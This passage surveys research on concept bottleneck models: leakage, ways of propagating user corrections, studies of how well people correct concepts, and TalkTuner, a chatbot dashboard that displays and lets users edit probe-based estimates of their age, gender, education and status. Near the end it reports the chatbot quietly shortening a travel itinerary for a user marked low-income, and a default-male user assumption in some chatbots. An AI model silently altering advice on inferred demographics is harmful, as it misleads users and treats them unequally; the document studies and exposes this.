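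Most concept bottlenecks pass "soft" values (probabilities or scores) to the final classifier instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose that a classifier has to tell blue jays from bluebirds and has only one concept, "blue wing". Both species have blue wings, so the concept should be useless. But suppose that the network recognizes the wing more easily on a blue jay, and gives "blue wing" a probability of 0.8 for blue jays and 0.6 for bluebirds. In training, the final classifier can learn to use this difference, for example by computing

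p(blue jay) = σ(20 × (ĉ − 0.7))

where ĉ is the concept's probability and σ is the sigmoid function. A value of 0.8 makes "blue jay" 88% likely, and a value of 0.6 makes it 12% likely, so the classifier gets both birds right.

Now a user looks at a photograph of a bluebird, sees that the wing is certainly blue, and changes the 0.6 to 1. The formula then returns a probability of 99.8% for "blue jay". The correction was accurate, but it erased the signal the classifier used to tell the two species apart, because a blue jay's wing would also get a 1.

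The difference between 0.8 and 0.6 is an example of leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage by training models on the knee X-rays with one concept at a time. Predicting the arthritis grade from a concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to estimate the concept from the X-ray, should have done no better, but their errors were between 0.44 and 0.50. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, so a single estimated concept carried almost as much information about the grade as all ten together.

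Sequential and independent training gave errors close to those from the true values, which suggested that leakage came from training the two parts together. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training leaks too. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The true value of both was always "no", so the true values couldn't help predict whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, given only the predicted probabilities, was right about this 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

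The first network was never trained to tell odd numbers from even ones. But the probability it assigns to "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between fours and other digits. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the probability retains information about a digit's shape, which the second network can use.

Mahinpei and colleagues also measured how leakage makes up for a missing concept. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were true, and gave the model only two of the three. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because when the two disagree, the answer depends on the third. A jointly trained model reached 0.999. Its value for either concept it had been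 given predicted the missing one with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with the 0.5 expected without leakage.

Giving the model a spare, unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem. The unit did not reliably represent that concept, and it sometimes contained information about the other two concepts.

### Rounding to yes or no

A simple remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final classifier. The blue jay's 0.8 and the bluebird's 0.6 both become 1, so the classifier never learns to use the difference. Corrected values are also 0 or 1, so they match the kind of input the classifier was trained on.

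Strictly binary concepts make a model less accurate if they don't contain all the information the task requires. Binary concepts are usually used with independent training, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes part of the lost accuracy to this training method because it keeps the two parts of the model from adapting to each other.

Rounding concept values to yes or no doesn't rule out leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts, defined by dividing the digit images at random, captured a surprising amount of information about the images. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases, whatever the questions are. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing how well soft and binary concepts predict the answer. If the soft values do much better, the list of concepts probably needs revising.

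### Corrections that spread

Even without leakage, correcting one concept may not be enough. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who sees that the model has missed the yellow primary colour of a yellow warbler. The model has probably underestimated the yellow of the crown too, but an ordinary bottleneck changes only the concept that the user overwrites. The final classifier therefore receives a description of a yellow bird without a yellow crown.

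The user can correct the related concepts one by one, but this takes time. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which halving the error took 43 corrections on average when a program chose the concepts at random, and 12 with a better selection policy.

Models that represent the dependence between concepts can update the other concepts automatically when a user corrects one. An autoregressive model predicts the concepts in a fixed order, using the earlier ones to predict the later ones. To find how a correction affects all the others, it samples many combinations of concepts and weights them by how well they fit the correction. In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' comparison, such a model took 15 times as long to run as an ordinary bottleneck.

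Their own stochastic model avoids the sampling of one concept after another. For each image, it predicts a score for every concept and a covariance for every pair, which states how strongly the two scores vary together. When a user corrects concept A, the score of a related concept B changes according to the standard rule for normal distributions:

new B = old B + cov(A, B) / var(A) × (corrected A − old A)

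Suppose the model scores "yellow breast" at −1 and "yellow belly" at −0.5, and that each score has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The user marks the breast as yellow. This "yes" must be converted to a score before the formula can use it, and using the 95th percentile, as *Concept Bottleneck Models* does, could move the belly's score in the wrong direction. If the percentile were 3 and the model had already scored the breast at 3.4, confirming that the breast was yellow would lower the belly's score.

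Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the most extreme score in the right direction that is still plausible under the model, using a 99% confidence region. For a single concept, this is 2.58 standard deviations from the estimate, so the breast's score rises from −1 to 1.58. The belly's score rises by 0.8 × 2.58, or 2.06, to 1.56, which raises the probability of a yellow belly from 38% to 83%.

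On the bird photographs, the stochastic model was 69.9% accurate before corrections, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary binary bottleneck, and took about the same time to run. Its accuracy rose faster with corrections, especially the first few. The autoregressive model matched its accuracy only after a program had corrected nearly all the concepts. The stochastic model's probabilities also reflected its uncertainty better, so it helped more to correct the concepts with probabilities closest to 0.5 first.

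The rule also spreads mistaken corrections, and it can give wrong results when a bird really does have a yellow breast and a white belly. The number of covariances grows with the square of the number of concepts. The 112 bird concepts need 6,328 variances and covariances per image, and a set of 892 concepts that the researchers also tried needs about 398,000.

### When the concepts are right and the answer is wrong

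*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) keeps concepts consistent in a different way. One network scores how badly an image fits a class, a second how badly the image fits a set of concepts, and a third how badly the concepts fit the class. The model searches for the concepts and class that minimize a weighted sum of these scores, called the energy. After a user corrects a concept, the model holds it fixed and searches again for the other concepts and the class.

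Before any correction, the energy-based model got all 112 concepts right on 71.3% of the bird photographs, compared with 39.6% for the best of the other models. The bird data favour this kind of method because all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so recognizing the species is enough to predict every label. On photographs of faces, where the labels vary from picture to picture, the energy-based model got all eight concepts right 47.8% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the best of the other models.

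When a program supplied some of the true concepts, the energy-based model also predicted the remaining ones best, but its class predictions were less accurate than an ordinary bottleneck's. Xu and colleagues explain that the ordinary model has a strict bottleneck, so a few correct concepts can change its answer substantially. In the energy-based model, one of the three networks compares the image directly with the class, so the image can affect the answer without going through the concepts. Correcting the concepts doesn't change that network's score.

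### Embeddings and practice corrections

Concept embedding models build a side channel into the concepts themselves to recover accuracy. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, an embedding v⁺ for "present" and an embedding v⁻ for "absent". It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

A user who marks the concept as present sets p to 1, so the final classifier receives v⁺ alone. But the network computes v⁺ from the image, and v⁺ can carry much more information than whether the concept is present. Suppose v⁺ is (1, 0.3) and v⁻ is (0, 0.3), and the second number in each indicates the species. Raising p from 0.2 to 1 changes the mixture from (0.2, 0.3) to (1, 0.3). If the final classifier relies only on the second number, the correction has no effect.

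The usual remedy is to make corrections during training too. For each example, the program randomly picks some concepts and replaces their estimated probabilities with the true labels before the model predicts the class. The final classifier is penalized for errors after a correction, so it has to learn to predict the class from corrected mixtures. This training also shapes v⁺ on images that have the concept and v⁻ on images that lack it, which makes the two embeddings more distinct.

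The available comparisons are consistent with this explanation. Vandenhirtz and colleagues left out the practice corrections to avoid giving any model an advantage, and found that the embedding model responded poorly to corrections. Xu and colleagues included them, and found that the embedding model predicted classes better than their own model after corrections. The studies also differ in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the practice corrections.

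Practicing corrections during training makes the model respond to them but leaves the side channel open. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines this kind of training with a way to spread corrections. Its model represents how the named concepts and the additional variables in the side channel depend on each other, so correcting a concept also updates those variables.

### A penalty on surplus information

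Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training is insufficient because it rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't stop the unit from encoding other things. They add a penalty that pushes each unit to keep only the information relevant to its own concept.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead limit how much the concept values reveal about the image as a whole. With X for the image, Z for the network's internal description of it, C for the concepts and Y for the answer, training maximizes

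I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C)

Here I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. The first two terms keep the concepts tied to the network's description and useful for the answer, and the third penalizes everything else they retain from the image. In practice, the network predicts an average and a spread for each concept's score, then adds random noise with that spread. The noise makes small differences between scores, such as 0.8 versus 0.6, harder to use as a signal.

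The researchers added the penalty to six kinds of bottleneck. The table shows bird results for five of the model versions they tested, with and without one form of the penalty. The leakage score measures unwanted information within individual concepts, and lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, without / with | Leakage, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, joint training | 65.0% / 65.5% | 4.31 / 2.56 |
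| Binary, independent training | 64.4% / 69.1% | 3.77 / 3.69 |
| Soft, joint training | 70.8% / 72.6% | 4.69 / 2.00 |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% / 77.4% | 3.90 / 2.72 |
| Embeddings trained for corrections | 75.9% / 77.3% | 8.74 / 6.07 |

The penalty improved every model in the table on both measures. The models are harder to compare with each other because they use different networks and training lengths. When Galliamov and colleagues trained the soft model ten times as long, its accuracy rose to 79.5% without the penalty and 81.0% with it. Longer training closed less than half of the gap between the soft model and an ordinary network, which reached 91.9%.

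The model with strictly binary concepts avoided much of the leakage, but its accuracy started low. Accuracy rose slowly as a program corrected the first few groups of concepts and became high only after many corrections, so this model is a poor fit for a user who has time for only two or three. The soft model started with higher accuracy, but its accuracy dipped partway through the series of corrections, which the researchers attribute to leakage.

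On photographs of animals, the soft model was 87.6% accurate without corrections. Its accuracy averaged 84.8% across different numbers of corrected groups, so supplying true concept values made it worse on average. With the penalty, the average was between 91.5% and 92.2%, depending on the penalty's form, and corrections helped.

The bird results are harder to interpret. The average accuracy with corrections was 54.4% for the soft model and about 65% with the penalty. Both are lower than the accuracies in the table, which doesn't fit the paper's description of a steady rise for the penalized models. The penalty also didn't help in every case. On the animal photographs, one form of it lowered the accuracy of the independently trained binary model from 83.6% to 82.3%, and the other lowered it to 83.4%.

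It is also unclear why the penalty works. The penalty should reduce how much information the concepts retain about the image, but in estimates by Galliamov and colleagues, some ordinary bottlenecks retained less than the penalized ones. They suggest that ordinary bottlenecks discard useful as well as unnecessary information. If so, the penalty may help partly by preserving more of the information needed for the answer.

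### Editing a network that has no bottleneck

The remaining option is to leave the trained network whole and edit its activations until a probe reads the corrected concepts, as in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. The edited activations z′ are those that minimize

λ · L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where z is the original list of activations, q is the probe, c′ contains the user's concept values, and L_C is the concept loss. The distance d keeps the edit small. A large λ makes the probe's reading match the user's values more closely, and a small λ keeps the activations closer to the original.

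Editing the activations can change the probe's output without changing the answer. Suppose fluid in the lungs raises two of a network's activations, but the probe reads the first and the later layers use only the second. The smallest edit that makes the probe report fluid changes only the first activation, so the diagnosis stays the same.

To prevent this, the researchers fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further. For each training example, a program edits the activations to match true concept values, and training adjusts the network to give the right answer y afterwards. The general objective is to minimize

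(1 − β) · L_Y(g(z), y) + β · L_Y(g(z′), y)

where g stands for the later layers and L_Y is the task loss. The first term preserves accuracy without edits, and the second rewards correct answers after them. In their experiments, the researchers set β to 1 and trained only the later layers. The earlier layers continued to produce the same activations, so the probe remained valid. As with concept embeddings, the network learns to respond to corrections by practising them.

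The method made the greatest difference on chest X-rays. The network had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the concepts were individual labels taken from radiologists' reports, so a single true finding should nearly determine the answer. Yet editing the concepts did not usefully change the original network's predictions, even when a program supplied the true labels. After fine-tuning, edits improved the predictions, and the network outperformed a concept bottleneck.

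Fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy in this test. Without edits, the AUC was 0.789 for the original network, 0.808 for the fine-tuned one and 0.765 for the bottleneck. Training the network to predict the concepts made concept readings slightly more accurate but did not make edits effective. Converting the finished network into a bottleneck gave an AUC of 0.801, but correcting its concepts improved its predictions only slightly, had no effect or made them worse.

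A bottleneck can still be the better choice if its concepts cover the task. In simulated data where the concepts fully determined the answer, edits worked much better on a bottleneck than on the original network, and fine-tuning the original network only made edits work about as well as they did on the bottleneck. When the researchers left out some of the relevant concepts, the original network was more accurate than the bottleneck, and it stayed more accurate after fine-tuning made it more responsive to edits.

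The fine-tuned network's answers don't have to pass through the concepts, so the probe's readings don't fully explain how the network reached them. But developers need concept labels only for a small validation set, and they can use networks that would be too expensive to retrain. The researchers applied the method to activations from Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, after judging that retraining it as a bottleneck would exceed their computing budget.

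## How well people make the corrections

Almost all the reported accuracy gains from correcting concepts in an image classifier come from simulations, in which a program enters the dataset's labels as the corrections. The simulated user always knows the right value, is certain of it, and examines the last image as carefully as the first.

In the knee simulation from *Concept Bottleneck Models*, most of the "true" values came from a single radiologist, who made the readings before the model was trained and so couldn't be swayed by its estimates. But a user who sees the model's estimate first may accept it without checking.

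### Uncertain answers

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people recruited online to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 features, such as wing colour or tail shape, participants picked the plausible options and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. This produced 4,984 answers. About half the photographs were ones the researchers' models usually got wrong.

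Most participants' probabilities matched the usual features of each species reasonably well, partly because they correctly gave zero probability to rare colours such as purple. But participants were overconfident at both ends of the scale. Options they rated as very unlikely were right more often than they predicted, and options they rated as nearly certain were right less often. The researchers suspect that participants saved effort by considering only a few options and rounding high probabilities up to 100%. Some apparent errors were accurate details missing from the species labels.

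The researchers then fed these answers to concept embedding models. Some answers corrected a model's prediction of the species, but others turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. This happened even though the program chose the order of the corrections using knowledge that no real user would have, a method from earlier work by Chauhan and colleagues. The participants never saw the models' estimates, so the experiment tests the quality of their answers but not how they would work with a model.

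Simulations on the bird data usually avoid this problem by using the annotators' majority vote for each species. Collins and colleagues found that accuracy after corrections was markedly higher with these pooled labels than with individual annotators' labels, so a simulated user resembles a group of annotators more than a single person.

An interface that lets users express doubt has to turn the doubt into a number. The people who originally labelled the bird photographs could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". When the researchers tried different probabilities for "probably", the accuracy after corrections sometimes changed a lot. Models trained on uncertain labels handled uncertain corrections better, but too much uncertainty in the labels was harmful.

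### How many concepts people can check

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how well 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk recognized concepts as the number of concepts grew. Participants looked at ten photographs of scenes and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", were present. The interface used their marks to calculate scores for four kinds of scene, and the participants guessed which kind a classifier had predicted. A comparison group saw example photographs of each kind of scene instead of concepts.

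| Shown to participants | Median time per image | Concepts found, of those present | Classifier's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | n/a | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' marks gave the predicted scene the highest score. The researchers used only images for which the dataset's labels gave that scene the highest score, so a simulated user following those labels would have scored 100%. Real participants scored about 64%, barely more than the group with example photographs, and that group finished sooner.

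With 32 concepts instead of eight, participants missed more and spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept rather than 2.2. Even at the faster pace, checking all 112 concepts in the usual bird model would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph. A user who starts from a model's estimates might be quicker, since only the wrong ones need changing, but the participants in this study had no estimates.

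Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how often each explanation matched the classifier's prediction. Only 6% chose 64, while 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit reflects people's preferences more than their ability, because the largest drop in how well participants found the concepts came between 8 and 16.

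### Correcting six concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, gave people a working bottleneck model with only six concepts. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 participants distinguished two species of sparrow by features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. The researchers assigned each participant one of four kinds of support and gave no feedback on their answers.

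| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Model's answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Model's answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Letting people change the concepts added at most one percentage point to the benefit of seeing them. On emails, all three supported groups did better than the group without support, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, and neither clearly beat the group that saw only the model's answer. The sparrow comparison is less reliable because the researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed were in the group without support.

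Seeing the concepts helped some users reject the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, participants who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw the concepts but couldn't change them.

Participants who could change the concepts left most of the wrong ones alone. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones for emails, and 33% and 5% for sparrows. At these rates, users can introduce more errors than they fix when most concepts are already right. If the model gets one of an email's six concepts wrong, users would on average fix 0.22 wrong concepts and spoil 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 right ones. For a sparrow with one wrong concept and five right ones, they would fix 0.33 and spoil 0.25. Some of the changes may have been experiments, and whether an email conveys "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion.

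Participants' accuracy followed the same pattern. They did no better on the emails where they changed a concept (82%) than on the others (83%), but on sparrows they were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't.

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, the group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% of participants who saw only the model's answer. The researchers think people need to use the feature actively to get its full benefit. But they removed less active people from only one group, so the remaining participants may have done better partly because they were more motivated. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the whole difference, because leaving out participants who never changed concepts had no such effect for emails.

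People who used the control also had a slightly lower opinion of the model afterwards. Compared with participants who saw only its answer, they agreed less in both studies that the model could outperform a novice. That may be reasonable, since they had seen its mistakes.

### Dermatologists and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a study whose participants included 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each decided whether each of ten images showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A bottleneck model with 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", provided a second opinion, which was right for 70% of the images. All the doctors could adjust the concepts with sliders, and half of them also saw heat maps.

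Seven of the 12 doctors made a total of 93 changes. They diagnosed 78.6% of their images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the five who made none. The changes usually made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve and tended to get worse as the changes accumulated. Furby and colleagues think the model weighted the concepts differently than doctors would. Leakage could have the same effect.

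However, the doctors weren't always trying to correct errors. The researchers classified 45 of the 93 changes as exploration, because the doctor chose an intermediate value or moved the same slider more than once. A diagnosis computed after this kind of experimenting is a poor test of how well careful corrections work.

The researchers also checked whether doctors relied too much on the model. On the 88 images where the doctors changed nothing, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time, although the model was right for only 70% of the images overall. On the 32 images where they made changes, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors trusted the model too much when they didn't interact with it. But doctors probably used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model, which would produce the same difference.

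The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of Blackjack, 14 of them with a model's advice. The model's concepts were facts about the cards, such as the player's total. The researchers compared an accurate and a less accurate model, with several kinds of support for each. Participants who saw only the accurate model's advice chose the best move 84.6% of the time, and those who also saw its concepts did so 91.0% of the time. For the less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%.

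Changing the concepts had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, though there were signs that it helped with the less accurate model. Among participants who saw no heat maps, those who made changes chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who could have made changes but didn't. With the accurate model, those who made changes did worse, at 83.8% compared with 86.6%.

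Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had changed a concept and on 77.1% of the others. Furby and colleagues see a risk of over-trust, since accuracy didn't rise by as much. Agreement may also have been higher because some players adjusted the concepts until the model recommended the move they already wanted.

These results are weak evidence for clinical use. The study didn't test the dermatologists without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped them, and the researchers don't report how long the changes took. The dermatologists also had no patient histories and only one image per case.

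### Choosing which concept to ask about

If users will correct only a few concepts, a program can at least direct them to the ones that matter most. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of ranking them. With ĉ for the model's estimate that a concept is present, three of the rules are:

- **Uncertainty** puts the concepts with ĉ closest to 0.5 first.
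- **Contribution** multiplies ĉ by how strongly the answer responds to a small change in it.
- **Expected change** computes the answer with the concept set to 0 and to 1, measures how far each result is from the current answer, and averages the two distances with weights 1 − ĉ and ĉ.

The rules can disagree completely. Suppose a classifier separates blue jays from bluebirds with the formula

p(blue jay) = σ(1 + 4 × crest − 3 × red breast + 0.5 × white belly)

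For one photograph, the model estimates 0.3 for the crest, 0.9 for the red breast and 0.5 for the white belly, which gives "blue jay" a probability of 44%. If the user confirmed a crest, the probability would rise by 49 percentage points to 93%. If the user ruled it out, the probability would fall by 25 points to 19%. The expected change is therefore 0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 25, or about 32 points. (Shin and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the same order here.)

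The last two columns add the time a user needs to check each feature, using invented numbers. The crest takes longest because a branch partly hides it.

| Concept | Distance from 0.5 | Contribution | Expected change | Time to check | Change per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 0.2 | 1.2 | **32 points** | 12 s | 2.7 points |
| Red breast | 0.4 | **2.7** | 11 points | 3 s | **3.8 points** |
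| White belly | **0.0** | 0.25 | 6 points | 3 s | 2.0 points |

Ranking by uncertainty puts the belly first, although the belly hardly affects the answer. Ranking by expected change puts the crest first, and ranking by either contribution or expected change per second puts the breast first. The best choice also depends on where the model is wrong. If the breast only looks red because of the evening light, correcting it would raise the probability of "blue jay" to 92%, but ranking by uncertainty puts the breast last because the model is confident that it is red.

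On the bird data, the uncertainty policy halved the error with 12 corrections instead of 43. After 20 corrections, it had reduced the error by more than 16 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for random choice. The advantage shrank when the program corrected related concepts as a group, and halving the error took 7 groups instead of 11. On images of skin disease, the expected-change policy did best, but by a smaller margin. Ranking concepts by the size of the model's actual error did very well on every dataset, but calculating that ranking requires knowing the right values.

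Shin and colleagues also compared the cost of the rules. For k concepts and n corrections, expected change costs

τ_g + (2k + 2) × τ_f + n × τ_i

where τ_g is the cost of estimating the concepts, τ_f that of computing an answer from them, and τ_i that of one human correction. With 112 concepts, the program has to compute 226 answers, whereas uncertainty needs only one. This matters only if computing is expensive compared with the user's time, which the researchers consider unrealistic. Their formula charges the same for every correction, so it can't favour a visible breast over a hidden crest. They also consider sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, so that experts can spend more of them on the difficult cases.

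Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank combinations of up to three concepts instead of single ones. They train a set of small decision trees to imitate the model's final classifier. For each image, they find the branches that apply and give priority to the combinations whose contributions differ most between the possible answers. On birds, replacing the original classifier with the trees lowered accuracy without corrections from 79.8% to 75.9%, but the trees were more accurate after corrections to three combinations, which require up to nine answers from the user. The trees also take plain yes-or-no values, which may account for part of the gain.

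Three PhD students labelled the concepts in a small set of news articles and restaurant reviews that the model had misclassified. Correcting concepts in the order chosen by the trees fixed more of the mistakes, and in fewer steps, than choosing concepts at random. A ranking based on the weights of a linear classifier did worse than random choice. Because the set contained only misclassified texts, the test couldn't detect corrections that would have made a right answer wrong.

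In the studies by Bogani and colleagues and by Furby and colleagues, participants decided what to change, so neither study shows whether a ranking would have helped them. Rankings that work in simulation may direct people to questions they can't answer. When a bird's tail is hidden, the model's prediction of its shape is likely to be uncertain, but the user can't see the tail either. Collins and colleagues therefore argue that a program should consider what the person is likely to know as well as how uncertain the model's predictions are.

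## A chatbot that shows users its picture of them and lets them change it

People who worked with concept bottleneck models left most of the wrong concepts uncorrected. Corrections should be easier when the concepts describe the users themselves, because people know their own age and education. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues, describes their chatbot TalkTuner. A panel beside the chat window shows the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and the user can change them.

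TalkTuner runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a language model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Meta did not design the model to estimate these attributes, but people's writing often reveals them. *Language Models Model Us*, a write-up of a project from the winter of 2023–24, reports that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about essay writers from their text alone. Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for such inferences in LLaMa2Chat's activations and called what they found the "user model".

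### Conversations with invented users

To train their probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users with an assigned attribute, such as a college education. To check the conversations, they had GPT-4 guess the user's attribute from each one and compared its guess with the assigned attribute.

The researchers trained two sets of linear probes. For a reading probe, the program adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, in which the chatbot is about to state the user's age or another attribute. The probe reads the activations at the last word of that sentence. A control probe instead reads the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot starts its answer.

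The panel shows the output of the reading probes, and the control probes provide the directions for edits. Both kinds are trained because a model about to state a user's age may be in a different internal state from one about to plan the user's holiday. A direction found in the first situation may have little effect in the second.

Both sets of probes were very accurate on the invented users, but so was a much simpler method. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the released conversations (2,900 to 4,500 per attribute) using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with no language model. The table compares its accuracy with the probes' published accuracy. The second column shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

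| Attribute | Guessing | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The word-count classifier did about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes. The models had written the invented users to display their attributes, so the text usually revealed them. Some clues also came from the writing style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's users and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy on gender fell to 76%.

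The probes' accuracy therefore can't establish that LLaMa2Chat forms a picture of its user, because the probes could have relied on traces of the same words. As Garg points out, their accuracy doesn't rule out such a picture either. A better test would use conversations that don't state the attribute explicitly.

### Eight steps along a direction

When a user changes an attribute, TalkTuner replaces the activations x with

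x′ = x + 8θ

where θ is the control probe's direction for the value that the user wants. It makes this change in layers 20 to 29 of the network's 40 layers.

Suppose θ has length 1, and the probe for "low status" computes a score of −2, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 12%. Adding 8θ to the activations raises the score by 8, to 6, and the probability to 99.8%. Moving the activations along a linear probe's direction always raises its score, so this result doesn't show that the chatbot's advice will change.

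Chen, Wu and colleagues tested the advice with 30 questions per attribute and counted how often the answers changed to suit the new setting. With the control probes, 28 to 30 answers did, depending on the attribute (a success rate of 0.93 to 1.00). With the reading probes' directions, 24 to 28 did (0.80 to 0.93). The control probes did better, but by a few questions per attribute.

Other ways of choosing a direction may not work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports on seven meant to make a model answer more questions correctly, including using a probe's own weights as the direction. None consistently helped on new questions, though the tests were small.

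The layer where a probe is most accurate may be the wrong one to edit. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies dialogues in which a model has to infer its partner's expertise, and examines the layer where that expertise can be read separately from the layer where it shapes the output.

The 30-question tests give evidence that the directions affect the answers, which the probes' accuracy can't show. But the tests don't show what was in the activations before the edit, because a direction that makes answers suitable for children could work even if the model had never estimated the user's age.

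### Nineteen people and three interfaces

In the user study, 19 people tried three versions of the chatbot. One was an ordinary chat window, another added the panel of estimates, and the last also let users change the estimates. Participants asked for everyday advice, such as what to wear to a party or how to plan a trip.

After six turns of conversation, the estimates were right 78% of the time on average. This is well below the reading probes' accuracy on invented users, as expected, since the participants had no reason to display their attributes. It is still better evidence that the probes work outside their training data than the results on invented users are. But the participants were highly educated, so always guessing "college" would have been right about most of them on education.

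The estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are below 78%, so they presumably include the earlier turns, when the chatbot had less text to base its estimates on. With so few participants, one or two unusual conversations could explain much of the gap. If the gap is real, women would have to correct the panel more often than men to get the same benefit.

Later work on other models suggests one possible cause. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, averaged the internal representations of users in three newer chatbots to find the user that each model assumes by default. In all three, this default user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though the confidence of these readings was not very high. A chatbot that initially assumes its user is male will be right about men from the first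 message, but will need evidence before it is right about women. Nobody has tested whether this explains TalkTuner's results.

Participants liked seeing the estimates, felt more in control with the panel and were willing to use the controls. These results are encouraging, but the session was short and the controls were new. In Bogani and colleagues' larger studies, about a third of the people who could change a model's concepts never did.

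### A shorter holiday for a poorer user

The controls also let participants see how the chatbot used its estimates of them. One participant asked for a travel plan and received a ten-day itinerary. After the participant set socioeconomic status to low, the itinerary was eight days long.

The chatbot shortened the trip from ten days to eight without being asked and without mentioning it. A traveller with little money might have preferred ten days in a cheap hostel to eight in a hotel. In an ordinary chat window, a user who got the eight-day plan would have no reason to suspect that a longer one existed. One changed itinerary doesn't show how often this happens, but it gives the user something specific to object to.

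Some participants still wanted the stereotyped answer when the stereotype fitted them. Someone who asks what to wear to a party, for example, usually wants suggestions for their own gender and age, and would find advice meant for everybody less useful. The chatbot produces both welcome and unwelcome answers by combining its estimate of the user with associations from its training data, so removing all influence of the estimates would make the advice worse for people whom the associations suit.

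TalkTuner leaves this decision to the user, who can keep the estimate, change it or compare the answers. But the user can't change what the model associates with each estimate. "Low status" makes a trip both cheaper and shorter, and no setting gives one without the other. Users are also limited to the values TalkTuner offers. It has only two for gender, so a non-binary person can only replace one wrong estimate with another.

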